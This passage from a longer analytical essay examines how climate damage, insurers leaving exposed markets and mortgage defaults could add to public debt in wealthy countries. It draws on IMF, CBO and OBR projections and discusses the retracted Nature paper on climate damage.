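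Floods could lead to mortgage defaults even on undamaged homes. *Neighbourhood flood damage amplifies mortgage default cascades* (Valle, Kandhai and colleagues, 2026) simulates households in Limburg, a Dutch province on the river Meuse, each with an income, savings and a loan. In the model, floods reduce home values and put some people out of work. In the worst flood scenario, the share of mortgage holders who lose their homes each year rises from 0.42 to 0.91 percent. The increase comes from households that can still pay but decide to stop, and about 38 percent of those households live in undamaged homes.

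The model's assumption about how readily households stop paying is not based on data, so the doubling is an illustration. Valle and colleagues cite American research on people who owed more than their home was worth, which found that this debt alone caused only about 6 percent of their defaults. Dutch lenders can also pursue a borrower's other assets, which makes choosing to default costly.

The model is more useful for showing how sensitive a cascade is to the strength of the effect between neighbors. Even without floods, a modest increase in that strength, from 0.15 to 0.2 on the model's scale, raises total foreclosures from 1.5 to 4.6 times what they would be with no neighbor effect. In the loop formula, total = first effect / (1 − *g*), that would correspond to *g* rising from about 0.33 to 0.78. Another American study that Valle and colleagues cite found that each foreclosure led to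 0.3 to 0.6 more within a tenth of a mile. If each of those had the same effect in turn, the cascade would seriously amplify local foreclosures, to 1.4 to 2.5 times the first wave, before dying out.

The evidence on lost tax revenue comes from storms. Jerch, Kahn and Lin (2023) found that a major hurricane reduced the revenue of local governments on America's Atlantic and Gulf coasts by 6 to 7 percent for at least ten years. Their spending on public services fell by about 6 percent, and borrowing became more expensive. These results support steps 6 and 7, though a loss of that size forces a town to cut services without making it fail. Higher premiums alone should reduce revenue more slowly. California, for example, taxes most homes on their purchase price plus a small yearly increase, so a fall in home prices takes years to affect a town's budget.

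### Who pays when insurers leave

When a private insurer leaves, the risk usually moves to the public. Keys (2025) warned in a presentation that regulating premiums to keep them low would cause more insurers to leave and shift risk to the states. A state insurer can spread a large loss by charging other people. Florida's state insurer, Citizens, can add a surcharge to most insurance policies in the state, including car insurance, so drivers who own no home may help pay to rebuild houses on the coast.

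Most American homes have no flood insurance. The federal government provides most flood policies because private companies largely stopped selling them in the twentieth century. Its program charged many owners less than their risk justified. Congress canceled $16 billion of the program's debt in 2017, but the program owed the Treasury about $22.5 billion by early 2025. The federal government also normally pays at least 75 percent of the cost of repairing public buildings and roads after a declared disaster.

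Britain's temporary scheme, Flood Re, began in 2016. It lets insurers pass on the flood risk of exposed homes at a fixed price, and a levy on all home insurers covers the rest of the cost. It excludes homes built since 2009, to avoid encouraging construction on flood plains. The scheme is due to close in 2039, by which time flood defenses and better-protected houses are supposed to have made ordinary insurance affordable. If they haven't, several hundred thousand households could face much higher premiums at about the same time, and the government would have to extend the scheme or let their homes lose value.

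France and Spain rely on permanent public systems funded by a compulsory surcharge on property insurance. Spain's public insurer paid for most of the insured damage from the Valencia floods. France raised its surcharge from 12 to 20 percent in 2025 because claims had grown. Under such a system, step 3 may never happen, and policyholders instead pay for climate damage through something close to a tax.

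### First Street's 55 million movers

The best-known projection of climate-driven property losses and relocation in the United States is from First Street, an American company that sells estimates of climate risk. In February 2025 it projected that climate change would reduce American property values by a net $1.47 trillion by 2055, and that more than 55 million Americans would move within the country to less vulnerable areas, 5.2 million of them in 2025. The Real Deal (2025), a property magazine, noted that the report drew on peer-reviewed models but had not itself been peer-reviewed.

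An important assumption is that regulators let insurers charge the full price of risk. Premiums would then rise by an average of 29.4 percent, according to Axios' *Climate change could erase $1.4 trillion in real estate value* (2025). Correcting premiums that are too low today accounts for 18.4 percentage points of that increase, and a worsening climate accounts for only 11. American premiums rose by nearly as much after inflation between 2017 and 2024, while the national housing market kept growing.

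The 55 million figure is also less dramatic than it looks, because over 30 years it averages about 1.8 million people a year, in a country where more than 25 million move every year. Axios describes the 55 million as people who will relocate to safer areas. An account from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, describes them as people who "will consider climate risks when moving", which could include a family that moves for a new job and happens to choose a house on higher ground. On that reading, the projection gives little indication of how many would have stayed if the climate had not changed.

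Most past moves have been short. First Street reported in 2023 that neighborhoods with a high flood risk lost about 3.2 million people between 2000 and 2020, but many of those neighborhoods were in metropolitan areas that kept growing. A family that moves five miles inland still pays taxes to the same state and may keep the same jobs and schools. Small towns are in more danger because a household that leaves usually starts paying its property tax to another town.

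Florida's net gain of residents from other states fell from about 300,000 in the year to mid-2022 to about 64,000 in the year to mid-2024. Insurance probably contributed to the drop, along with expensive houses and high mortgage rates. Florida has the worst insurance problem of any state, but its population still grew by more than 400,000 in the year to mid-2024, mainly through immigration.

### A comparison with 2008

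Inside Track x (Re)Insurance raises the concern that many uninsured homes could set off a crisis like that of 2008. Thallinger's claim about capitalism would require a crisis at least that large.

*Housing, Climate Risk, and Insurance* (Keys, 2025) puts the value of American homes at about $48 trillion. The $1.47 trillion loss that First Street projects over 30 years is about 3 percent of that. American house prices fell by about 27 percent between 2006 and 2012, and the same percentage fall today would be a loss of $13 trillion. The property website Realtor.com estimates that homes worth $12.7 trillion, about one in four, face a severe climate risk (Fortune, 2025). Even if all of them became worthless, the loss would be slightly less than $13 trillion.

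Defenders of the parallel can point out that the 2008 crisis also began in a small part of the market. High-risk "subprime" mortgages totaled about $1.3 trillion. They did so much harm because banks had borrowed heavily to hold securities based on them, and nobody knew which banks had the losses. Officials also misjudged the danger. Trust and colleagues recall that Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, thought in 2006 that the housing market was unlikely to derail growth.

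Problems in a small share of the market could therefore still be dangerous. The speed of price falls and the amount homeowners have borrowed matter more, and on both counts insurance looks less dangerous than subprime lending did. The largest relative fall in house prices Keys and Mulder found, 11 percent in the most exposed places where risk is rising, took several years. A buyer who put down 20 percent would still have equity after an actual fall of that size. Banks also hold more capital than they did in 2007. But a small bank that lends mainly in one coastal county could still fail, and several large disasters in a single year could make prices fall much faster than they have so far.

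The US government would probably take much of the loss from mortgage defaults before the large banks did. It has controlled Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac since their rescue in 2008, so if enough borrowers in exposed regions defaulted, the cost of the two companies' mortgage guarantees would fall on the federal budget, which would also be paying for disaster aid and flood insurance.

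## How public debt in wealthy countries becomes unsustainable

A government can carry a large debt for decades without trouble if its economy's growth rate matches the interest rate on that debt. Link 3 of the chain, in which interest and debt push each other up until the government loses control, therefore depends on growth as well as the size of the debt.

### The debt equation

Economists project a debt ratio one year at a time:

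next year's ratio = this year's ratio × (1 + interest rate) / (1 + growth rate) − primary balance

The interest rate here is the average rate on the whole debt, which changes more slowly than the rate on new borrowing. The growth rate includes inflation because neither debt nor GDP is adjusted for it. Interest raises the debt-to-GDP ratio by adding to the debt, while growth lowers it by increasing GDP. A primary deficit (a negative primary balance) adds to the ratio every year.

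Suppose a country starts with a ratio of 100 percent, runs a primary deficit of 2 percent of GDP every year and grows by 4 percent a year. Its debt ratio would then be:

| Average interest rate | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 110 | 119 | 127 |
| 4 percent | 120 | 140 | 160 |
| 5 percent | 131 | 165 | 202 |
| 6 percent | 143 | 195 | 257 |

Raising the interest rate from 4 to 5 percent adds 42 percentage points to the debt-to-GDP ratio over 30 years. When the interest rate is below the growth rate, the ratio eventually levels off even though the deficit continues indefinitely. At 3 percent interest, the ratio would approach about 208 percent, though only after centuries. At 4 percent or more, it rises without limit, which makes the debt unsustainable.

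At 5 percent interest, the government would need a primary surplus of about 1 percent of GDP at the start to hold the ratio of debt to GDP steady, but nearly 2 percent after 30 years. If it began with a primary deficit of 2 percent, it would need tax rises and spending cuts worth about 3 percent of GDP now, or nearly 4 percent if it waited 30 years.

### Where wealthy countries stand

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects world public debt to pass 100 percent of GDP before 2030, a level last reached just after the Second World War. Dabla-Norris and Valdes (2026) report in *Rising Sovereign Yields Raise the Fiscal Stakes* that the average ten-year borrowing rate of the Group of Seven (G7), the seven large wealthy democracies, rose by more than a percentage point between February and September 2026, to its highest level in nearly two decades. They expect governments' average interest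 cost to rise from 2.3 percent in 2021 to 3.7 percent by 2031.

Governments have also been borrowing for shorter periods. Nearly 30 percent of the debt of the G7 and Spain falls due within a year, according to AsiaOne's *IMF dials up calls for urgent fiscal consolidation* (2026). Higher market rates therefore reach their budgets sooner. In a number of countries, interest rates on debt now exceed expected growth. But governments can still borrow. IMF head Kristalina Georgieva said in October that "markets are functioning" (Curcio, 2026, *Beneath the Surface of Resilience, IMF Warns of Rising Debt*).

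World totals hide large differences between countries. The April 2026 *Fiscal Monitor* from the IMF gives these ratios, in percent of GDP:

| Country | Gross debt, 2025 | Gross debt, 2031 (projected) | Net debt, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 207 | 193 | 137 |
| Italy | 137 | 136 | 128 |
| United States | 124 | 142 | 97 |
| France | 116 | 121 | 109 |
| Canada | 114 | 104 | 10 |
| United Kingdom | 102 | 103 | 94 |
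| Spain | 100 | 90 | 85 |
| Germany | 63 | 74 | 47 |

Gross debt is everything a government owes, and net debt subtracts its financial assets. Canada's gross debt is high but its net debt is close to zero, mainly because its public pension funds own so many assets.

In advanced economies other than the United States, average gross debt is projected to fall slightly, from 95 percent of GDP in 2025 to 93 percent in 2031. The United States and China account for most of the rise in world debt, so the projections don't fit a scenario in which debt grows out of control in every rich country. But Rodrigo Valdes, who runs the IMF's fiscal department, said in October that this year's budget results were worse than the IMF had expected in April. The *Fiscal Monitor* also estimated a 1 in 20 chance that world debt will exceed 117 percent of GDP by 2028.

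### America's interest and Britain's spending

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the US Congress's nonpartisan budget agency, expects federal debt to rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 120 percent in 2036 if laws stay the same. Its figures are lower than the IMF's partly because they leave out state and local debt. The CBO's longer projection reaches 175 percent in 2056, according to *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO's Long-Term Outlook* by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a Washington group that campaigns for smaller deficits.

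This path is close to the worked example. The primary deficit stays near 2 percent of GDP for 30 years, and a final debt ratio of 175 percent implies that the interest rate exceeds the growth rate by only about a third of a percentage point on average. Spending on health programs and Social Security, the public pension, rises by 2.9 percent of GDP, but higher tax receipts and lower other spending cover the increase. The total deficit grows because interest payments climb from 3.2 percent of GDP in 2025 to 6.9 percent in 2056. The CBO finished these figures before the Supreme Court struck down many of President Trump's tariffs, so they include some revenue that the government may not get.

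In Britain, the primary deficit itself is projected to grow. *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), from the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official but independent budget forecaster, covers the next 50 years. In its baseline scenario, spending other than interest rises from 40 percent of GDP in 2030–31 to 49 percent in 2075–76, while revenue stays near 41 percent. Net debt rises from 95 percent of GDP to about 300 percent. By the end, interest costs 12 percent of GDP a year, more than Britain now spends on health.

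Aging, the usual explanation, accounts for less of the rise than readers might expect. The OBR projects that health spending will grow from 8 to 13 percent of GDP, mostly because it assumes that productivity will keep rising more slowly in health care than elsewhere. Without such cost pressures, health spending would reach only about 9 percent. The state pension is projected to grow from 5 to 9 percent of GDP, and roughly half of that increase comes from the "triple lock", a promise to raise pensions each year by the highest of inflation, earnings growth or 2.5 percent. A government could break that promise, though doing so would be politically difficult. Climate damage is not among the main causes of either country's rising debt, so it would add to an existing problem.

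The OBR calculates that the British government would have to improve its primary balance by 3.8 percent of GDP in 2031–32, and maintain that improvement, to bring debt back to 95 percent of GDP in 2075–76. That is about what the country spends on education. If the government waited until the early 2050s, it would need an improvement of about 8 percent of GDP.

The comparison somewhat understates the cost of early action, because Britain would still have a primary deficit of about 3.5 percent of GDP in 2075–76 after the early adjustment, and its debt would be rising again. The late adjustment would leave a small surplus. Delay is still expensive because the government pays interest on the extra debt in the meantime.

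### Shocks and the feedback from debt to interest

The baseline assumes 50 years of smooth growth, which no country has had. The OBR therefore tests less favorable assumptions, along with some policies that would help:

| Scenario | Net debt in 2075–76, percent of GDP | Improvement in the primary balance needed from 2031–32 to end at 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 300 | 3.8 |
| The government's planned deficit cuts up to 2030–31 don't happen | About 490 | 7.3 |
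| The same, plus a major shock every nine years | 540 | 8.2 |
| State pension rises only with earnings | 260 | 3.1 |
| Health costs rise only with aging and incomes | 190 | 1.8 |
| Income tax thresholds rise only with prices | 150 | 1.1 |

Each shock adds 10 percent of GDP to the debt, so five of them, one every nine years, add about 50 points by 2075–76. Failing to make the planned deficit cuts adds about 190 points. This fits poorly with a scenario built on disasters, because ordinary political delay adds nearly four times as much debt as the shocks. However, the assumed shocks may be too mild. British net debt has nearly tripled as a share of GDP since 2005, and the OBR attributes the rise mainly to the financial crisis, the pandemic and the 2022 rise in energy prices.

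The OBR then lets debt affect interest rates. In its model, households that buy more government bonds have less to invest in private businesses, so interest rates must rise to attract more saving. Debt of 300 percent of GDP raises the rate by 2.2 percentage points compared with stable debt, and 540 percent raises it by 5.5. That is roughly 0.01 percentage point for each extra point on the debt ratio. The CBO estimates the effect for the United States at about 0.02.

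This loop is slow at first. When debt is 100 percent of GDP, an extra point of debt adds only 0.01 to 0.02 points a year to the debt through higher interest rates, even after the government has refinanced all its debt. At 300 percent, it adds three times as much because the higher rate applies to three times the debt. With the missed deficit cuts, the shocks and the feedback combined, Britain's interest rate reaches 9.6 percent instead of 4.1 percent, and its debt rises extremely steeply.

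In the model, debt of 300 percent of GDP also leaves GDP per person 14 percent lower than it would be with stable debt, because businesses have invested less. This loss is almost as large as the 15 percent fall in Barro's definition of an economic disaster, but it builds up over decades, so it fits decline much better than collapse.

High debt in one country also raises interest rates in others. When unexpectedly large bond sales by the United States raise its own rates by 0.1 percentage point, rates around the world rise by 0.08 to 0.09 points, according to an IMF estimate in CRFB's *IMF Warns of Risks from Rising Debt*. American borrowing could therefore weaken several wealthy governments in the same year by adding to their debt trouble.

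### Why the OBR does not call these forecasts

The OBR writes that its scenarios "should not be seen as forecasts", because a future government would almost certainly raise taxes or cut spending long before Britain's debt reached 300 percent of GDP. Josephs and Miles (2026), two of the OBR's leaders, repeat the warning in *2026 Fiscal risks and sustainability report*, the slides they used to present the results. The 300 percent figure measures how much policy has to change.

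Governments tend to put off cutting their deficits. British ministers have announced similar cuts several times since the pandemic, then postponed them after a shock, weak growth or a change of mind. Britain's current plan would produce the largest primary surplus since 2000–01. Valdes said in October that most governments elsewhere were considering more spending. Wealthy states will probably act before their debt triples, but some may well wait until lenders force them to.

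Artificial intelligence could improve or worsen these projections. In November 2025 the OBR estimated that AI would add 0.2 percentage points a year to British productivity growth over the next decade, with a range from less than 0.1 to 0.8. In its faster-growth scenario, which AI is one possible reason for, debt reaches 180 percent of GDP rather than 300, but only if the government doesn't spend the gains. If spending grows along with the economy, debt ends up only slightly lower than in the baseline. AI could also shift income from wages, which Britain taxes at about 46 percent, to profits, which it taxes at about 27 percent. If wages fell from 40 to 20 percent of GDP, an extreme case, tax receipts would drop by nearly 4 percent of GDP. Dabla-Norris and Valdes add that investment demand and the expectation of AI-driven growth are already helping to push up interest rates. The IMF warned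 in April that a sudden fall in AI stocks could make borrowing harder, according to *IMF cautions countries against broad fuel subsidies to deal with energy shock* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026). Georgieva says growth helps but can't come fast enough to bring debt under control on its own (Kurtenbach, *IMF chief urges US and wealthy nations to rein in debt*, 2026).

### Whether debt has a threshold

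Many warnings assume that public debt becomes dangerous above a particular share of GDP, often 90 or 100 percent. The best-known source for this is *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), in which the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff grouped advanced countries by debt ratio. They reported that growth since 1945 had averaged about 3 percent a year in countries with moderate debt, but −0.1 percent in those with debt above 90 percent of GDP.

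Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin (2013) rechecked Reinhart and Rogoff's calculation and found a spreadsheet error that left out five countries, along with missing years and unusual weighting of the averages. After corrections, average growth in countries with public debt above 90 percent of GDP was 2.2 percent a year. Reinhart and Rogoff correctly answered that growth was still lower in heavily indebted countries, but slow growth also raises the debt ratio, so the comparison can't show which caused the other. In 2014 the IMF economists Andrea Pescatori, Damiano Sandri and John Simon found no debt ratio above which growth clearly worsened. Countries with high but falling debt grew about as fast as others.

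Other economists look for the debt-to-GDP ratio at which lenders would stop lending. Atish Ghosh and colleagues (2013) studied how advanced countries had reacted to rising debt. Governments raised their primary balances at first, but then became unwilling to keep raising taxes or cutting spending, which the economists called fiscal fatigue. They used this pattern to estimate limits of roughly 150 to 260 percent of GDP, depending on the country. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in 2023 that the American limit was about 200 percent. Under the CBO's projection, US debt would still be below that in 2056.

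A fixed limit on debt is hard to find because it depends partly on what lenders believe. Suppose a country has debt of 100 percent of GDP, 4 percent growth and a parliament that will accept a primary surplus of at most 2 percent of GDP. If lenders trust it and charge 4 percent interest, it can stabilize its debt without any surplus. If they fear default and charge 8 percent, it will eventually need a surplus of 3.8 percent, which it can't deliver, so their fear is justified. Harold Cole and Timothy Kehoe described crises of this kind in *Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises* (2000). Long-dated debt gives a government time to win back trust, because the higher rate applies only to new borrowing. The move toward shorter borrowing is therefore a weakness, even where the debt ratio is stable.

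The OBR accepts that there is a tipping point but says its location is very uncertain. That seems the most reasonable position. A higher debt-to-GDP ratio makes a crisis more likely and more expensive, but nobody can predict when one will happen from the ratio alone.

### Japan and Britain in 2022

In 2022 Japan's gross debt was 228 percent of GDP and Britain's was 98 percent. Britain had the crisis.

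Japan borrows in yen, and its central bank owns close to half of the government's bonds. Japanese banks, insurers and pension funds hold most of the rest. For years the central bank also bought as many bonds as it took to keep the ten-year rate near zero, a policy it ended in 2024. Since then inflation has done much of the work. It has raised GDP in money terms, while the government still pays old, low rates on most of its debt. With a ratio of about 200 percent, growth one percentage point above the average interest rate lowers the ratio by about two points a year. The IMF expects Japan's ratio to fall by 14 points between 2025 and 2031. (It has also changed its definition of Japanese debt, so older figures near 250 percent are not comparable.)

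The IMF doesn't expect this to last. Japan's ten-year bond rate passed 2 percent in December 2025, and its thirty-year rate reached 3.4 percent. As old bonds fall due, the government must replace them at such rates, and the effect that now lowers the debt ratio by two points a year could reverse and raise it just as fast. Japan shows that a rich country can carry a very large debt for decades if its own citizens and central bank hold it, but it is a poor guide for a country that depends on foreign lenders.

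Britain's crisis began on September 23, 2022, when Kwasi Kwarteng, the finance minister, announced £45 billion a year of tax cuts with no plan to pay for them and no forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility. Inflation was already about 10 percent. Within days the government's thirty-year borrowing rate rose by more than a percentage point, to around 5 percent.

Pension funds made the fall in bond prices much worse. Many had borrowed to buy more government bonds. When prices fell, they had to hand over more cash as security, and they sold bonds to raise it, which pushed prices down further. On September 28 the Bank of England offered to buy up to £65 billion of bonds. It bought about £19 billion, and prices recovered. Bank of England researchers later attributed at least half of the fall in prices to the forced selling.

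Kwarteng lost his job on October 14, his successor canceled most of the tax cuts three days later, and Prime Minister Liz Truss announced her resignation on October 20. Long-term rates soon fell back to roughly their level before the announcement. The episode is good evidence that lenders can suddenly lose confidence in a wealthy state with an ordinary level of debt, and that a hidden weakness in the financial system can multiply the damage. But it did not resemble a collapse. A central bank with its own currency stopped the spiral in days, and the government backed down within a month.

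### How a wealthy state's debt problem ends

There are "few elegant, easy, or politically attractive ways to reduce debt", according to *Testing Debt Limits* (2026) in the IMF's magazine. Apart from unusually fast growth, a government has four options.

A heavily indebted government can raise taxes and cut spending. Belgium's debt was above 130 percent of GDP in 1993, and its governments ran large primary surpluses for more than a decade and brought it below 90 percent by 2007. It is now rising again, and the IMF expects it to pass 122 percent by 2031. Democracies can make such an adjustment, but it takes many years and later governments can undo it.

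Unexpected inflation works faster. If prices rise by 10 percent, a debt of 100 percent of GDP falls to about 91 percent, and bondholders and savers bear the loss. Lenders then ask for higher rates, so inflation works best on long-term, fixed-rate debt. It does little to reduce the burden of pension and health promises that rise with prices, which are the main source of Britain's problem. *Testing Debt Limits* nevertheless suggests that central banks may sometimes have to tolerate inflation above target while governments adjust.

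Governments can also make people hold their bonds at low interest rates, which economists call financial repression. After 1945 many capped interest rates, required banks to own government bonds and restricted the movement of money abroad. Reinhart and Belen Sbrancia found that interest rates in advanced economies were below inflation about half the time between 1945 and 1980. These low rates, along with fast growth and balanced budgets, helped bring American federal debt down from 106 percent of GDP in 1946 to less than 25 percent in the mid-1970s. Few savers noticed a large loss in any one year. A government that tried this now would have to stop savers from moving their money abroad, which would be much harder than in 1950.

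The last choice is restructuring, in which the government pays its lenders late or only in part. Greece did this in 2012, but it had no currency of its own to print. A state that borrows in its own currency has less reason to default, and doing so would hurt its own banks and pension funds, which hold many of its bonds. In the United States, Congress sets a legal limit on federal borrowing, and if it refused to raise the limit in time, the Treasury could miss payments even while investors were still willing to lend.

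## How climate damage adds to public debt

Climate change can raise a government's debt without any single great disaster, because people produce less in extreme heat and a smaller economy pays less tax. Link 4 of the chain, in which climate damage pushes governments toward losing control of their debt, works through six channels:

- Slower growth reduces tax receipts and raises the debt ratio.
- After a disaster, the government pays for rescue, repairs and help for households.
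- Adaptation, such as sea walls, bigger drains and cooling for hospitals, costs money before any disaster happens.
- If insurers or banks fail or withdraw, the government may have to rescue them or take over their risks, as state insurers already do in Florida and California.
- Drivers who switch to electric cars stop paying fuel tax.
- Lenders may charge more interest to a government that they think is exposed.

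The loss of fuel tax comes from efforts to stop the warming rather than from the warming itself, but it reaches the same budget.

Small changes in these channels add up over time. Take the earlier example of a country that starts with debt of 100 percent of GDP and pays 5 percent interest. Suppose climate damage lowers its growth from 4 to 3.7 percent a year and raises its primary deficit from 2 to 2.5 percent:

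| Change to the example | Debt ratio after 30 years |
|---|---|
| None | 202 |
| Slower growth only | 218 |
| Larger primary deficit only | 220 |
| Both | 236 |
| Both, with interest at 5.5 percent | 265 |

Losing 0.3 percentage points of growth a year leaves GDP about 8 percent smaller after 30 years. Most of the disagreement about climate and debt comes from uncertainty over whether climate change will do that much harm to a wealthy country, which is the hardest thing to establish.

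### Why damage estimates differ

William Nordhaus's damage function is the best known. In the 2023 version of his model, built with Lint Barrage, the share of GDP lost is about 0.35 percent multiplied by the square of the warming in degrees Celsius, or about 3 percent at 3°C. The loss applies to the level of GDP, so the percentage lost would stop growing if warming stopped.

In *Global non-linear effect of temperature on economic production* (2015), Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel compared each country's growth in its warmer and cooler years. They found that growth was highest at an average annual temperature of about 13°C. Warm years sped up growth in cold countries and slowed it in hot ones. Assuming that output lost in a hot year never comes back, they estimated that a high-emissions path would leave the world 23 percent poorer in 2100 than it would have been without further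 warming.

Estimates of climate damage depend heavily on whether output is assumed to recover after each loss. If heat reduces a country's output by 1 percent every year and output recovers each time, GDP is 1 percent below its normal path after 50 years. If output never recovers, the losses accumulate and GDP is about 39 percent lower. Matthias Kalkuhl and Leonie Wenz (2020) found no evidence of permanent effects on growth in data from more than 1,500 regions. They estimated a loss of 7 to 14 percent of world output at 3.5°C of warming.

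Estimates of climate damage depend on how long the effects on growth last, as Ishan Nath, Valerie Ramey and Peter Klenow (2025) show most clearly. In a comparison by the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), their estimate of the loss at 3°C of warming is 12 percent of world GDP if the effects last a long time but eventually fade, and 27 percent if they are permanent.

Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig (2024) found that a further 1°C of warming would reduce world GDP by 12 percent. Most researchers use each country's own temperature, but Bilal and Känzig used the world average, which captures damage that local temperatures miss because it is more closely tied to extreme heat, storms and heavy rain. However, there is only one global temperature record, so a few hot years that coincided with an oil crisis or a recession could distort the result.

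| Estimate | Loss of world GDP | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus and Barrage | 3 percent | 3°C of warming |
| Kalkuhl and Wenz | 7 to 14 percent | 3.5°C by 2100 |
| Nath, Ramey and Klenow | 12 or 27 percent | 3°C by 2099, with fading or permanent effects |
| Bilal and Känzig | 12 percent | A further 1°C |
| Burke, Hsiang and Miguel | 23 percent | High emissions, by 2100 |

The actuaries' 50 percent loss doesn't belong in this table, because they assumed the temperature at which the economy would be ruined instead of estimating it from data. The table's figures are also world averages, which usually overstate the losses of a cool, rich country. Under Burke's curve, Finland would gain from moderate warming.

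### The retracted paper

One estimate much higher than these strongly influenced finance ministries and central banks. In *The economic commitment of climate change*, published in *Nature* in April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz studied about 1,600 regions over four decades. They included rainfall and temperature swings as well as average temperatures, and allowed harm from a bad year to last up to ten years. They projected that world income would be 19 percent lower by mid-century, whatever happened to emissions, and 62 percent lower by 2100 if emissions stayed high.

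Critics then found large errors in Uzbekistan's recorded output for 1995 to 1999. Without Uzbekistan, the projected global loss for 2100 dropped from 62 to 23 percent, as Woodward and Ballard reported in *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted* (2025). A separate critique was that Kotz and colleagues had understated the margin of error. They had not allowed for neighboring regions sharing the same heatwaves and droughts, which means their 1,600 regions provide much less independent evidence than the number suggests.

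*Nature* retracted the paper on December 3, 2025. The authors told Retraction Watch (2025) that they "broadly agree with the issues raised". They had corrected the data and method, but the journal judged the changes too large for a correction, according to *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), a statement from their employer, the Potsdam institute PIK. They planned to submit a new version for review.

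Their revised analysis puts the mid-century loss at 17 percent instead of 19, with a wider range of uncertainty. They maintain in a PIK statement (2025) that climate change does substantial economic harm, and that this harm outweighs the cost of ambitious climate policy. Other research supports the first claim, as the table shows. But the researchers changed both their data and their method, so the small change in the result offers little reassurance until others have checked the revised analysis.

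The retraction matters for public debt because the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and regulators, had built the paper's damage function into its 2024 scenarios. Those scenarios put the loss at 15 percent of world GDP by 2050 and 30 percent by 2100, three times the NGFS's earlier estimates, according to Carbon Tracker's *New NGFS scenarios represent progress on climate risk implications for financial institutions*. On the day of the retraction, the NGFS (2025) warned users to take it into account when interpreting the results. The NGFS's estimates of gradual climate damage to GDP depend on the paper, but its short-term scenarios don't, and its estimates of the cost of cutting emissions mostly don't. It promised a new method for the scenarios due at the end of 2026.

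According to an opinion article in the Western Standard, the policy analyst Roger Pielke Jr. says the paper also affected work at the CBO, the World Bank, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the OBR. The OBR's own documents confirm the paper's connection to its work.

EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* argues that climate change is a threat even if the right damage figure is disputed. That is true in general, but a finance ministry needs the figure because it would budget very differently for a loss of 3 percent of GDP than for a loss of 15 percent.

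### What Britain's budget office found

The OBR published the most detailed official estimate for a wealthy country in July 2025, five months before the retraction. It used the NGFS damage function based on work by Kotz and colleagues. The OBR projected that if warming reaches 2.9°C in 2100, British GDP in 2073–74 would be 7.8 percent lower than it would be without climate change. If warming stays below 2°C, the loss would be 3.2 percent.

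The OBR estimated the extra borrowing caused by lost GDP by assuming that tax receipts fall in proportion to GDP but public spending falls only half as much. Hospitals and pensions cost almost the same when GDP is lower. If GDP is 7.8 percent lower, spending is 3.9 percent lower, so spending that would have been 47 percent of GDP becomes 49 percent. Receipts stay the same share of GDP, so the OBR finds that damage adds 2 percent of GDP to the primary deficit by the early 2070s. With interest on the accumulated debt and the direct costs of floods and heatwaves, annual borrowing is 4.3 percent of GDP higher.

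The direct costs of climate damage, such as the rescue and rebuilding that most collapse scenarios describe, are small. In Britain at least, the fiscal danger comes mainly from decades of slightly weaker growth.

The OBR published several totals for the debt that climate change would add by 2073–74. They look inconsistent but count different things:

| What the total includes | Added debt, percent of GDP |
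|---|---|
| Climate damage, before interest | 43 |
| Climate damage, with interest | 56 |
| The same, plus new public spending on the move to net zero emissions | 74 |
| The same, plus lost fuel duty that earlier projections already included | 108 |

Interest accounts for 22 of the 74 points. About 13 of those 22 come from damage (the difference between the first two rows) and the other 9 from spending on the transition. The OBR attributes only 16 of the 34 points between 74 and 108 to lost fuel duty. Interest on the borrowing that replaces this revenue probably explains most of the rest. In another OBR scenario, a new tax on driving and lower public investment save about 19 points directly, and reduce the debt by 40 points once the avoided interest is included.

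Part of the 43-point increase would occur without any extra borrowing, because climate damage shrinks GDP. The OBR projected that debt would pass 270 percent of GDP by the early 2070s even without climate damage. If GDP were 7.8 percent smaller, the same debt would be about 293 percent of GDP, or 23 points higher. If Britain had held its debt at 95 percent of GDP, the same fall in GDP would add only 8 points. Climate damage therefore raises the debt ratio much more in a country that is already heavily indebted. This supports the small loop between links 3 and 4, in which debt is the larger factor.

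Governments also have some choice about the cost of the transition. The OBR put it at £803 billion by 2050–51, or 21 percent of GDP, and about two thirds of that is lost tax revenue. Fuel duty raised £24.4 billion in 2024–25 and would fall to almost nothing by 2050 as drivers switch to electric cars, but a government can tax driving in some other way. In the OBR's scenario with a new driving tax and low public investment, climate change adds 34 percentage points of GDP to the debt instead of 74. Britain has no similar control over the damage, which depends mostly on other countries' emissions.

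Varying the damage estimate produces a wider range. If the loss of GDP is half the central figure, climate change and the transition together add 45 points. If it is double, close to the NGFS's global figure, they add 137 points.

### How much of the estimate survives

The retraction removes the main evidence for the OBR's figure, though it doesn't prove that the figure is too high. In 2024 the OBR used the previous NGFS damage function, based on Kalkuhl and Wenz, which gave a GDP loss of about 5 percent and added 33 points to the debt, compared with 56 points a year later. Until the NGFS replaces its current function, 33 points is the better supported figure.

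The OBR's estimate could still be too low. It leaves out several dangers that the OBR lists, including tipping points, disrupted supply chains, insurers withdrawing cover and migration from places that become uninhabitable. It also leaves out adaptation, because nobody has reliable figures on how much the government spends on it. Adaptation would add to spending but should reduce the damage.

To avoid relying on national averages, James Rising and colleagues at the London School of Economics (2022) estimated each kind of damage separately and added them up. They put the total for Britain under present policies at 3.3 percent of GDP by 2050 and 7.4 percent by 2100. The 2100 figure is similar in size to the OBR's loss but comes about 25 years later, and it doesn't depend on the retracted paper. A weakness of this method is that it counts any type of harm nobody has studied as zero.

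*Comprehensive national climate damage assessments framework applied to the UK*, a 2026 study from the Grantham Research Institute, calls existing estimates "fragmented, incomplete and deeply uncertain". The UK therefore lacks a settled estimate of its own climate damage, even though it has some of the world's best economic data. The study uses emulation, a method that quickly approximates slower, more detailed models, so researchers can value many more climate risks together.

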